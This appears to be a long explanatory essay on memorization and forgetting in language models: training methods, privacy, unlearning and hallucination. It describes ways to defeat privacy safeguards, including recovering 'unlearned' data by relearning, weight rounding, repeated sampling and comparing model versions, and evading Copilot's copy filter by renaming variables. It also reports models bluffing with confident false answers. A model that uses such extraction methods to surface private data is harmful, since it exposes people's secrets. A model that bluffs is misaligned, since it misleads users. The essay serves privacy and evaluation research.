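Karpathy told Patel that training on internet text gives a model two unrelated things, knowledge and general ways of solving problems. He thought the knowledge was probably holding models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly when a task departs from what is on the internet. He wanted researchers to remove much of it and keep what he called the "cognitive core". He guessed that a billion weights might be enough for this core, when the leading models had around a trillion. Such a model would have to look up many facts, but it would be able to identify which ones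 it lacked. He said that people's poor ability to memorize is "a feature, not a bug", because it forces them to find general patterns.

Karpathy gave an example from his own programming, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy had written his own version of a standard piece of code, and the AI models helping him kept trying to use the standard one.

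### A model with a fleeting memory

Cognitive scientists have long suspected that children learn grammar well partly because they can't remember the exact words they hear. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested this idea on small language models. When a model predicts the next token, it gives each earlier token in its context window a weight. Thamma and Heilbron multiplied these weights by a retention factor that shrank with distance. At a middle setting, a token a tenth of the way back through the window kept about a third of its weight, and one halfway back kept about an eighth.

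Thamma and Heilbron trained the models on 10 million words, mostly transcribed speech and text for children, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The first version did worse than models with perfect memory and made many spelling errors, apparently because it was losing the start of a word before it reached the end. People briefly keep the last few words they hear almost perfectly, so the researchers added a buffer of five to ten tokens in which nothing faded. With the buffer and a strong enough decay, the forgetful models did better than the others.

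The gains were small but consistent. Each forgetful model was compared with an ordinary model that started from the same weights and read the same text in the same order. The forgetful models predicted the next token better, by about as much as two ordinary training runs differ. On a grammar test that checks whether a model gives the acceptable sentence in each pair a higher probability, they gained 1.0 percentage point, or 2.3 points after training on 100 million words. They improved most clearly where the relevant words are fairly close together, as when a verb has to agree with its subject.

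The forgetful models were worse at predicting how long readers spend on each word. Readers tend to slow down at words they did not expect, so the probabilities a model assigns to words can help predict reading times. Thamma and Heilbron tested the models on data from 181 people who read stories by pressing a button for each new word, and on eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper articles. The forgetful models did worse on both datasets, mainly because of rare words, and no existing explanation fully accounted for this. Wang and colleagues were similarly surprised when their note-taking model scored more like people but made different errors from theirs.

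The experiment supports the idea that losing exact wording can help a model learn a skill, but the forgetting happened only in the context window, and the weights could still store a sentence word for word. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink in models that train on billions or trillions of tokens, because these can learn from the text itself that nearby words usually matter most. Novels and computer code, where a detail can matter many pages later, might give different results even at the experiment's small scale.

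### What "optimal compression" measures

A result about much larger models seems to point the same way. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, argued that training is a form of lossy compression in which a model keeps only what helps it predict the next token. They examined the internal states that a model computes as it reads. From these they estimated how much the states reveal about the text just read and how much they reveal about the text to come, and took the ratio:

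optimality = information about what comes next ÷ information about what came before

A value near 1 means the states carry almost nothing about the input except what helps with prediction. OLMo 2 7B went through two phases during training. Its states first gained information about the coming text, then slowly lost information about the input. A version with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but not the second.

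Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models. The ratio correlated at 0.52 with the models' average scores on six benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Information about the coming text by itself had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08). The better models had discarded more information about individual tokens and kept more about how neighboring tokens combine.

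The study did not measure whether models do better when they forget more of their training text. Its estimates describe what passes through a model while it reads a sample of web pages, and mostly concern a few tokens at a time. They don't show whether the weights can reproduce a book. OLMo 2 32B approached optimal compression, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted Wikipedia passages from it word for word. Because the models also differ in their training data and methods, the correlation can't show that better compression caused the higher scores.

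### A subject seen once

The main theoretical argument against forgetting began with a puzzle about image classifiers. They often match the given labels for 95% to 100% of their training images but only 50% to 80% of new ones, so they must have stored many labels they could not have worked out, including wrong ones. The best classifiers should not do this if overfitting were as harmful as people thought.

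Feldman (2019) offered an explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showing that a model may need to memorize labels to predict well when the data have a long tail, meaning many subjects that each come up very rarely. He counted a label as memorized if a model gets it right after training on the labeled example but probably would not have without it.

Suppose a model is trained on 50,000 questions about which of ten families a plant belongs to. A few plants come up constantly and thousands hardly ever. Moonwort comes up once, and nothing the model has learned about other plants reveals its family. A single appearance isn't enough to determine whether moonwort will come up again about once in every 50,000 questions, which would make the answer worth keeping, or practically never.

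Feldman calculated the average cost of forgetting for a standard long-tailed pattern, in which the second most common subject is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 possible subjects and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, concern a subject that appears only once. Each of these subjects will come up an average of 0.47 times in the next 50,000 questions. A model that has forgotten them all can still guess, and will be right one time in ten:

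8,500 plants × 0.47 questions each ≈ 4,000 questions

4,000 questions × 0.9 ≈ 3,600 extra mistakes, or about 7% of 50,000

Even the best possible model would get about 15% wrong, because some plants never appeared in its training. Forgetting everything that appeared only once would raise the error rate to about 22%. Many of the 8,500 stored answers will turn out to be useless, but there is no way to tell in advance which ones. Feldman also notes that limits on memorization reduce accuracy most for groups that are rare in the data.

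Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on real image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They found that some unusual training images whose labels the model had memorized improved its accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

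Feldman's result is about answers. The model has to retain which family moonwort belongs to, but it can do so without retaining a single sentence from the botany book. The result also doesn't explain why a model would recite *Harry Potter*, which it sees many times in training. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the more general point that the texts language models memorize do not come from the long tail.

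Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) later proved, in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, that for some prediction problems every sufficiently accurate model must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including information that turns out to be irrelevant. The reason is again that some kinds of example appear only once in the training data. Someone who has seen only one moonwort can't tell which of its features all moonworts share, so it is safest to remember every feature. One of the problems is a variant of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which is close to what language models do. But Brown and colleagues constructed these problems for the proof, and it is unclear how much of ordinary text resembles them.

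### Taking the knowledge out

Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could separate Karpathy's cognitive core from what a model knows, and he expected the hypothesis to prove wrong because knowledge is part of thinking. He accepted that carrying a lot of knowledge takes computation and that many tasks need only a little. But he wrote that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence and much less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb", as young people are. He had noticed the same habit in coding models that Karpathy complained about, but he attributed it to their failure to change course when told that a case is unusual. If he is right, deleting what they know about the usual case would not fix that failure.

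The two views are closer than this suggests. Karpathy told Patel that a model needs some knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up could not "think in your head". He wanted it to have a basic curriculum without the esoteric parts, which would presumably include moonwort.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, built something close to this. They used software to replace the names of people, places, organizations and other particular things in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A model could then learn how biographies usually go without learning which details belonged to which person. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model on the original text. The models had up to 3 billion weights and were trained on up to 20 billion tokens.

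The models trained without names did no better than about chance when answering factual questions from memory. When they had a passage to read, they did better than matching models trained with names. On one standard reading comprehension test, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 56.7% without names in its training and 49.8% with them. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to read without learning who anyone is. But the software also replaced the names in the test passages, which suits models trained that way, and both sets of models were small and weak by current standards. Cohen and colleagues also removed only facts about named things. The training text kept its dates, numbers and common nouns, so a model could still learn that ferns have spores.

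The best model size also differs for facts and skills. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that a larger model was the better choice for factual questions and more text was the better choice for programming, even after they accounted for how much of the training text concerned each. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. A small model could therefore program well despite poor general knowledge. This gives Karpathy some support, though Roberts and colleagues used programming as a stand-in for reasoning in general.

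### Taking only the wording out

Developers worried about extraction may not want to remove any facts. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced the goldfish loss, a way to avoid storing the wording in the first place. The model reads every token during training, but the training doesn't correct its predictions for some of them. If the model later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess those tokens. On most tests, models trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones. They learned more slowly for each token they read, but caught up once training had corrected their predictions for the same number of tokens.

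*Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained with the method. To check the method, the developers planted passages from old books in the training text. The paper reports that the models' continuations resembled the originals no more than unrelated books do, however often a passage had appeared.

Half-remembered wording can itself degrade a model's output. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, also planted book passages in training text and prompted their models with different parts of them. When a model failed to recall what came next, it often produced repetitive, incoherent text. Placing the passages later in the training window reduced the recitation and the incoherence without hurting general performance.

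Removing wording from a trained model is harder. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* attributes this to entanglement, meaning that a model recites text partly with the same mechanisms it uses for language in general. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested how far recitation can be separated from general language ability. They split some of the weights of OLMo 2 7B into components and ranked these by how strongly the model's average prediction error, over many texts, depends on each. Components that serve only a few passages rank low, because changing them doesn't affect the model's predictions on most texts. They then deleted the low-ranking components.

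After the edit, the model's exact recitation of a set of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The table shows the share of its original score that the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source to read | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
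| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Reasoning therefore survived the loss of wording, but arithmetic did not. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model followed the same steps as the original model to reach 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized its sums or exact calculation depends on components that few other tasks use. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of the damage may come from the method rather than the loss of wording.

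The model's recall fell most for rare facts. It remained about as good as before at naming a country's largest city, which many documents mention, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

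## Whether forgetting keeps private information from coming out

When Merullo and colleagues edited a model to stop it from reciting text, it also lost many rare facts, such as the names of chief executives. Most users would count that as damage, but a private person's address or medical history is also a rare fact, and that person may be glad if the model loses it. Almost by definition, nobody can extract information that a system has not kept. Researchers need to test whether developers can get a model not to keep something, and whether anyone can tell when they have succeeded.

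### Why anyone would want a machine to forget

Ali Boyle, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued in *Why AI must learn to forget* (2022) that engineers should build machines that forget. Boyle concedes that forgetting has drawbacks, such as the embarrassment of introducing yourself to someone you had a long dinner conversation with at an earlier conference. But Boyle thinks a machine that never forgot would be cognitively inefficient, because forgetting helps memory work properly, and socially dangerous, because forgetting helps people get along.

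The point about efficiency resembles Anderson and Schooler's. The social point depends on who is harmed when someone else remembers, which Rima Basu (2022) explains in *The Importance of Forgetting*. Basu argues that people have a fundamental interest in shaping who they are and how they appear to others, and that this interest extends to what others forget about them. The first American juvenile courts destroyed their records so that a child's offense would not affect the child's adult life. In 1965 the Supreme Court of Arizona wrote of burying youthful errors in "the graveyard of the forgotten past". Juvenile records now often include photographs, fingerprints and DNA, and courts share them with schools and social services. Each agency has its own rules for its copy, so erasing one copy may achieve little.

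Basu accepts that the duty to forget has exceptions, and that some crimes should perhaps stay on record forever. Basu also takes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum the idea that what people may properly say about someone depends on the setting. A doctor is entitled to know about a patient's rash, but does wrong by discussing it loudly when they meet in a shop. A language model is poorly suited to respecting such boundaries, because it learns from text written in every kind of setting and then answers whoever asks.

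### Never learned, removed or withheld

Suppose a hospital letter saying that a Mr. Marlow has epilepsy ends up on a public web page, where an AI developer's software finds it. A year later someone asks the developer's chatbot about Mr. Marlow's health and learns nothing, for one of three possible reasons. The developer may have dropped the page before training, so the model never learned the diagnosis. The developer may have trained the model on the letter and removed its effect afterwards. Or the weights may still hold the diagnosis, but a filter or a trained refusal keeps it out of the answer.

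The chatbot can give the same reply in all three cases, but the diagnosis is harder to extract in some than in others. If the model never learned it, no prompt will extract it. If the model is only withholding it, rewording the question may be enough. If the developer removed it, whether a prompt can still recover it depends on how thorough the removal was.

Basu distinguishes three kinds of forgetting in people. No-trace forgetting destroys a memory completely. Archival forgetting leaves it somewhere hard to reach, like a message on the 137th page of an inbox. Siloing walls it off, as people do with a friend's embarrassing moment. Basu thinks no-trace forgetting is probably impossible, because whoever orders the destruction has to remember what to destroy, and because the gaps can reveal what was removed. When a state tried to erase someone from history, historians could work out who it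 was by studying what was missing.

AI researchers often use "unlearning" to mean different things. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should mean removing the influence of specified data so completely that the result is almost indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. Under this definition, teaching a model to refuse a question is suppression, however well it works. The definition also lets researchers test unlearning by comparing the result with a model that never saw the data.

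### Keeping the text out of training

The surest approach is not to train on the letter at all. Removing duplicates reduces memorization, but a model may still memorize a text that appears only once, as Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Software that looks for repeated wording will also miss a letter, a forum post and a news story that all mention Mr. Marlow's epilepsy in different words.

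Developers can also filter out whole documents by topic. The best evidence on this concerns dangerous knowledge, not private facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training text, then tried to teach it to the finished models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, on 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best safeguards added after training. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing the subject during training, in addition to filtering, more than doubled the resistance.

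A model that relearns information slowly may still contain it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) includes a short proof that a model holds no information about excluded documents if its training was independent of them. Its experiments also show that rewriting some of a model's weights without changing what the model does can change how fast it relearns. For private facts, the proof matters more than relearning speed, since an attacker who has the private text to train on doesn't need the model.

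Private material is hard to find because some of it, such as a remark about "his seizures", lacks the kind of pattern that lets software spot an email address. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found that email addresses were the details they most often repeated exactly. Larger models repeated more, but even the smallest repeated some. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google saw no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorized. Both findings can be true, because developers prepare their training text differently and the tests differed.

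### Leaving out one token in four

A developer who wants to keep a document can train on it with the goldfish loss. Ordinary training minimizes the average of −log P over all tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The goldfish loss averages over only some of them:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)

Here Gᵢ is 0 if the method leaves out token i and 1 if it keeps it, and N is the number of tokens it keeps. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) mostly left out one token in four.

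In a passage of 50 tokens, that is about 12. Suppose the model has learned the other 38 perfectly and has an even chance of guessing each missing one:

(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096

The model then reproduces the whole passage about once in 4,000 tries. That rate depends heavily on how predictable the missing tokens are. If the model guesses each with a probability of 0.95, as it might in a string of stock phrases, it reproduces the passage 54% of the time. Longer passages are better protected. Hans and colleagues calculated that, with one token in three left out and guesses right 95% of the time, a model would reproduce a 256-token passage about 1% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary training. Leaving out tokens hardly protects a 16-token passage, for which the figures were 75% and 98%.

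The method has to leave out the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model will learn the missing ones from another copy. Hans and colleagues therefore use a fixed calculation on the 13 tokens before each token to decide whether to leave it out. This works for exact copies on different websites, but the method can leave out different tokens when two versions are worded differently.

In their hardest test of the goldfish loss, researchers trained a model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model recited 84 of them after ordinary training and none after training with the goldfish loss. Leaving out far fewer tokens than the goldfish loss does can be enough to limit copying. When Xu and colleagues planted book passages in training text, their largest ordinary model reproduced most of them with an overlap above 0.95 (out of 1) after 128 repetitions. With 2% of tokens left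 out, the overlap stayed below 0.4.

The goldfish loss cannot undo earlier training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes using it on a model with 405 billion weights that had already trained on Wikipedia. Recitation fell sharply but then rose slightly, probably because the model had already learned the tokens the loss left out.

Leaving out some tokens during training also doesn't hide whether a document was in the training data. Hans and colleagues trained a model 50 times on each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages, leaving out one token in four. A simple statistical test then identified 88.5% of those passages, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of passages that weren't in the training data. If a developer trained a model on an epilepsy clinic's letters, anyone who could show that Mr. Marlow's letter was among them would learn his diagnosis.

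### Limiting what one example can change

Hans and colleagues say plainly that their method comes with no guarantee. Differential privacy does, and its guarantee covers more than exact wording. Let D be the training data with Mr. Marlow's letter, D′ the same data without it, and M the training procedure, which involves some randomness. Let S be any set of possible results, such as all models that answer "epilepsy" when someone asks about him. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such letter and every such set:

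Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives a stricter guarantee. The number δ is a very small allowance for failure. Leaving δ aside, a budget of 2 means that including the letter in training can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4. If training without the letter had a one in a million chance of producing a model that gives the diagnosis, training with it has a chance of at most about seven in a million. With a budget of 16, the factor is e¹⁶, or about 9 million. The upper limit in the same example is then about 9, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. A model with such a budget may still leak very little, but the guarantee is too weak to show it.

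To achieve this, developers cap how much each example can adjust the weights and add random noise to the combined adjustment. Patterns that many examples share survive because their effects add up and the noise largely averages out. A detail from a single letter mostly disappears in the noise.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that was trained entirely under a privacy budget of 2. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) ran the standard 50-token test on about a million samples of its training text and found no memorization, even when they allowed a tenth of the passage to differ. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with showed some memorization.

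The protection was expensive. VaultGemma got 11% of the questions right on a trivia test, where an ordinary Gemma of the same size got 40%. Sinha and colleagues put its general usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. (Private training also makes false statements more common, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.)

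The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. For VaultGemma, an example was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences counted separately. Some documents could enter the training text up to seven times. The privacy budgets of the copies add up, so for a letter that appeared in seven sequences the factor would be e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Differential privacy therefore protects a secret that appears once much better than one that is repeated in the training text.

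### Removing what a model has already learned

Mr. Marlow may discover the letter only after the developer has trained the model. Retraining a large model without one letter would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get nearly the same result. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler method that penalizes the model for assigning the text a high probability. Other methods train the model on random answers or scramble its internal states when the subject comes up. Most of these methods also keep training the model on other text to limit the damage.

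Much of what these methods remove comes back easily. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had a model with 6 billion weights unlearn a set of research abstracts and computer code. One version of gradient ascent lowered its accuracy on these texts from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. After one more round of training on the same texts, accuracy returned to about 77%.

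This experiment alone can't show whether the model recovered the information or learned it again, because it had just been trained on the texts again. Xu, Yue and colleagues also found that training on other material, even unrelated material, brought back some of what was lost, though more slowly. That is harder to explain if none of the information remained. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model that was never trained on the data gets the same extra training. If the unlearned model consistently recovers faster, it probably still holds some of the information.

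Recovering the forgotten information may not require training. To save memory, developers often round a model's weights to 4 bits each, which leaves 16 possible values. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that unlearning often changes the weights so little that rounding cancels the change, much as 5.1 and 5.3 both round to 5. In some settings tested for *QUAIL* (2026), rounding restored more than 80% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

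Newer methods withstand rounding better. The method in *KUDA* (2026) largely withstood it, as did the one in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) for books. When the second method was used on news articles, rounding raised the model's score for recalled wording from about 1 to 6 out of 100, and its score for recalled facts from 19 to 29.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also bring out private information. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked small models questions about invented authors, repeating each question up to 128 times. The models could know about these authors only from training on their biographies. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one answer revealed the right fact.

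| Model | 1 try | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 29% | 89% |
| Then unlearned with NPO | 21% | 75% |
| Never trained on these facts | 17% | 62% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO, a variant | 11% | 55% |
| Unlearned with RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4% |

A model that had never seen the facts reached 62%, presumably by guessing, so the rise from 21% to 75% is less alarming than it looks. In a similar test on news articles, one question was which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model that had never trained on the article also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 tries. At 128 tries, NPO removed about half of what training had added to the untrained model's score. This is a partial success, but not reliable enough to protect a medical record.

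RULE's 4% is remarkable in the other direction. Someone who has never heard of an author will sometimes guess the author's field correctly, but this model almost never did. It seems to have learned to avoid the right answers, which by Yoon and colleagues' definition is suppression. An attacker could perhaps exploit this by looking for the plausible answer that never comes up. (Whether such a model reports its own ignorance truthfully is a separate problem.)

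Even completely removing data from a model can help expose it if an earlier version still exists, as it usually does once a developer has published the weights. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) examines models retrained without the unwanted data. An attacker who compared the models from before and after retraining recovered more of the deleted text than from the earlier model alone, with scores between 14% and 178% higher. The differences between the two models help show what the developer removed.

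### Blocking it on the way out

An output filter inspects what the model is about to write, without changing the model's weights. Ippolito and colleagues built one that blocks every verbatim copy above a set length. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence found in the training text, and if so the model has to choose another. For 800 gigabytes of training text, the list of repeated sequences took up 1.6 gigabytes.

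The filter blocked exact copies as designed, but models still produced close copies of memorized text, with altered spacing, a misspelling, or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had its own filter, which stopped it from reproducing a famous function from the video game *Quake*. When the researchers gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote out the function with French names. GitHub may well have improved its filter since 2022, but any filter that compares wording can miss altered copies.

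### When the gist is the secret

Private information can be revealed without the exact words. "Marlow suffers from seizures" does Mr. Marlow the same harm as "Mr. Marlow has epilepsy." Copyright is different, because changing the wording may be enough to settle a complaint. *Obliviate* (2025), a paper on protecting intellectual property, treats memory for exact text as the problem and memory for concepts as generally desirable.

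Methods that target wording can leave the meaning largely intact. Hans and colleagues scored how closely their models' continuations matched the Wikipedia articles in meaning. The model trained with the goldfish loss reproduced none of the articles word for word, but it still scored 75%, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had not trained on the articles. This is the ideal result for an encyclopedia. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports an experiment in which a weak intervention made exact copies rarer, while the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 31% to 36%. Some of these outputs may be former exact copies with a word changed.

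A diagnosis is also very short. If "epilepsy" takes up three tokens and the goldfish loss leaves out one token in four at random, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that it leaves out none of them. An attacker doesn't need to know how the letter began, either. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where the model produces the detail when given the original text that came before it, from associative memorization, where a prompt with the person's name is enough. Associative memorization is closer to how people remember private facts about each other.

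Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory in *TRAP*. They gave each patient in a set of real medical cases an invented code, such as ZYRA-4927, and trained models to name the diagnosis. Then they removed the case description and supplied only the code, so a model could do better than guessing only if it had stored which patient had which illness. The goldfish loss and most of the other methods they tried barely reduced what the models had stored. Differential privacy did reduce it, but it also eliminated most of what the models had learned from the cases.

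Rare secrets were the worst protected. In another experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for a person's favorite number, which was not in the supplied text. Stopping training at the right time usually limits memorization, but the other 1,980 examples kept the overall results improving for several more rounds, and by then the model had memorized the 20 numbers almost perfectly.

The researchers' own method, TRAP, trains two models on separate halves of the data. It penalizes one model wherever it is much more confident about a token than the other, since that confidence probably comes from a single record rather than a general pattern. This brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of accuracy on new cases. TRAP offers no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

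Losing detail while keeping the gist is therefore a poor way to protect secrets. A model with human-like memory could lose every sentence of the hospital letter and still retain the epilepsy diagnosis. Methods that can suppress the gist, such as differential privacy and TRAP, suppress whatever only one or a few records support. They would suppress Mr. Marlow's diagnosis, but also the moonwort's botanical family if only one document mentioned it. Feldman's argument for memorizing rare examples applies to the same data as the privacy argument for forgetting them, and the statistics don't show which rare facts are secrets.

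## When gaps in memory become false statements

Suppose a developer removes Mr. Marlow's epilepsy from a model's weights, and someone asks the model about his health. The model may reply that it doesn't know, or that he has diabetes, which is false and could harm him as much as the truth would. If the case against forgetting is right, the model will give the false reply, because a reconstructive system fills gaps with whatever seems likely. Models do often behave this way, but only some of the possible explanations involve memory.

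### Lies, errors and confabulations

"Hallucination" has become the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact. The word describes the output without specifying its cause. For people, there are finer distinctions based on whether speakers believe what they say, mean to deceive, and notice that their memory is blank.

| | Believes the statement | Means to deceive | Notices the gap in memory |
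|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Honest error | Yes | No | There may be no gap |
| Confabulation | Yes | No | No |
| Hallucination | Left open | Left open | Left open |

A brain-injured patient who confabulates may sincerely describe, in detail, a trip to the office yesterday, despite having been in a hospital bed for weeks. The patient isn't lying, because they believe the story. Confabulation also differs from an ordinary slip of memory, because the trip never happened.

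*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a looser use of "lie", in which a model may be said to lie when it contradicts its training data. By that standard, a model with a lossy memory would be lying whenever it got a half-remembered date wrong. This seems too harsh, since we don't call people liars for misremembering a date they once read.

A student who has forgotten a date and writes "September 30" in an exam is bluffing. Unlike someone who confabulates, the student notices the gap and is deceiving the examiner about what they know. The date itself isn't quite a lie, because the student hopes it is right.

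Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, though his birthday is in the autumn. The changing answers suggest that the model had no date stored. It was bluffing if something inside it registered that the date was missing, and confabulating if not, but the three answers can't show which.

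When the same model was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. This resembles an honest error, and many definitions would count it as a hallucination too. But a better memory would not have prevented it, because the word was in the model's context window. Models receive text as tokens, in this case something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes single letters hard to count. A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and found one D.

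### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala proved that certain models must produce falsehoods at a predictable rate, even if their training text contains none. They call a fact arbitrary if no rule would let anyone work it out, and their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows from a rule that a model can learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining* as another arbitrary fact, which a model can learn only from text that mentions it.

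The proof starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species the birdwatcher hasn't yet seen. Likewise, if 20% of the lunches in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of future posts will describe lunches that the text never mentioned.

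A calibrated model gives groups of statements the probabilities they really have, so it has to put about 20% of its probability on lunches it has never seen. It cannot tell which of those lunches took place, and the imaginable lunches that never happened vastly outnumber the real ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. A model that is somewhat miscalibrated may do better, which gives the bound:

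rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

If 20% of the facts appear once and the miscalibration is 5%, the model will produce false statements at least about 15% of the time:

20% − 5% = 15%

This is only a lower limit. Miscalibration of 5% makes a rate of 15% possible, but miscalibration can also raise the rate to 25%.

The corrections are usually small. In the simplest version, which holds with 99% probability, one of them is 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents, or 0.7 percentage points for a million documents. The other is 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. This is tiny for lunches, but a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the correction 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the original bound too weak to be useful for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues later proved a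 version for questions and answers in which the corresponding term is 2/364, about half a point. Under this version, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear only once in its training text. They also showed that a calibrated model need not do much worse.

The bound also assumes that no single unseen fact is much more likely than the rest, so it would overstate the errors about a man who eats the same lunch every day. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim about how often it must do so. It also notes that one version of the bound, which assumes less about the facts, becomes uninformative once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen possibilities.

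The bound would apply even to a model that remembered every lunch in its training text, because the 20% consists of lunches missing from that text. The lunches that appear once are used only to estimate how many others are missing. The bound is therefore poor evidence that forgetting causes false statements. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as a separate possible cause, which might explain why models invent references to scholarly articles. Most article titles appear in many places on the web, so the bound gives no reason to expect a model to get them wrong.

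A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. One that only recited random training documents would never produce a falsehood if those documents were accurate. But it would give no probability to new lunches, so its miscalibration would be at least about 20%. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful alternative, a program that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy well after that stage, but less well after further training meant to improve its answers.

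In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) repeated some training examples to make models overconfident about facts they had learned, and the models hallucinated less. Ramesh and colleagues report that the reduction reached 40% in the best case. When they repeated the experiment with a very simple model, they found a smaller and less regular improvement.

### Rewards for guessing

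After the first stage of training, developers could train models to admit ignorance, and to some extent they do. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 300 and scores 700. The other guesses and gets 30 of them right, so it scores 730 but also produces 270 false statements. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

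They propose that each question should state how confident a model needs to be before answering. If that threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75:

0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 3 points

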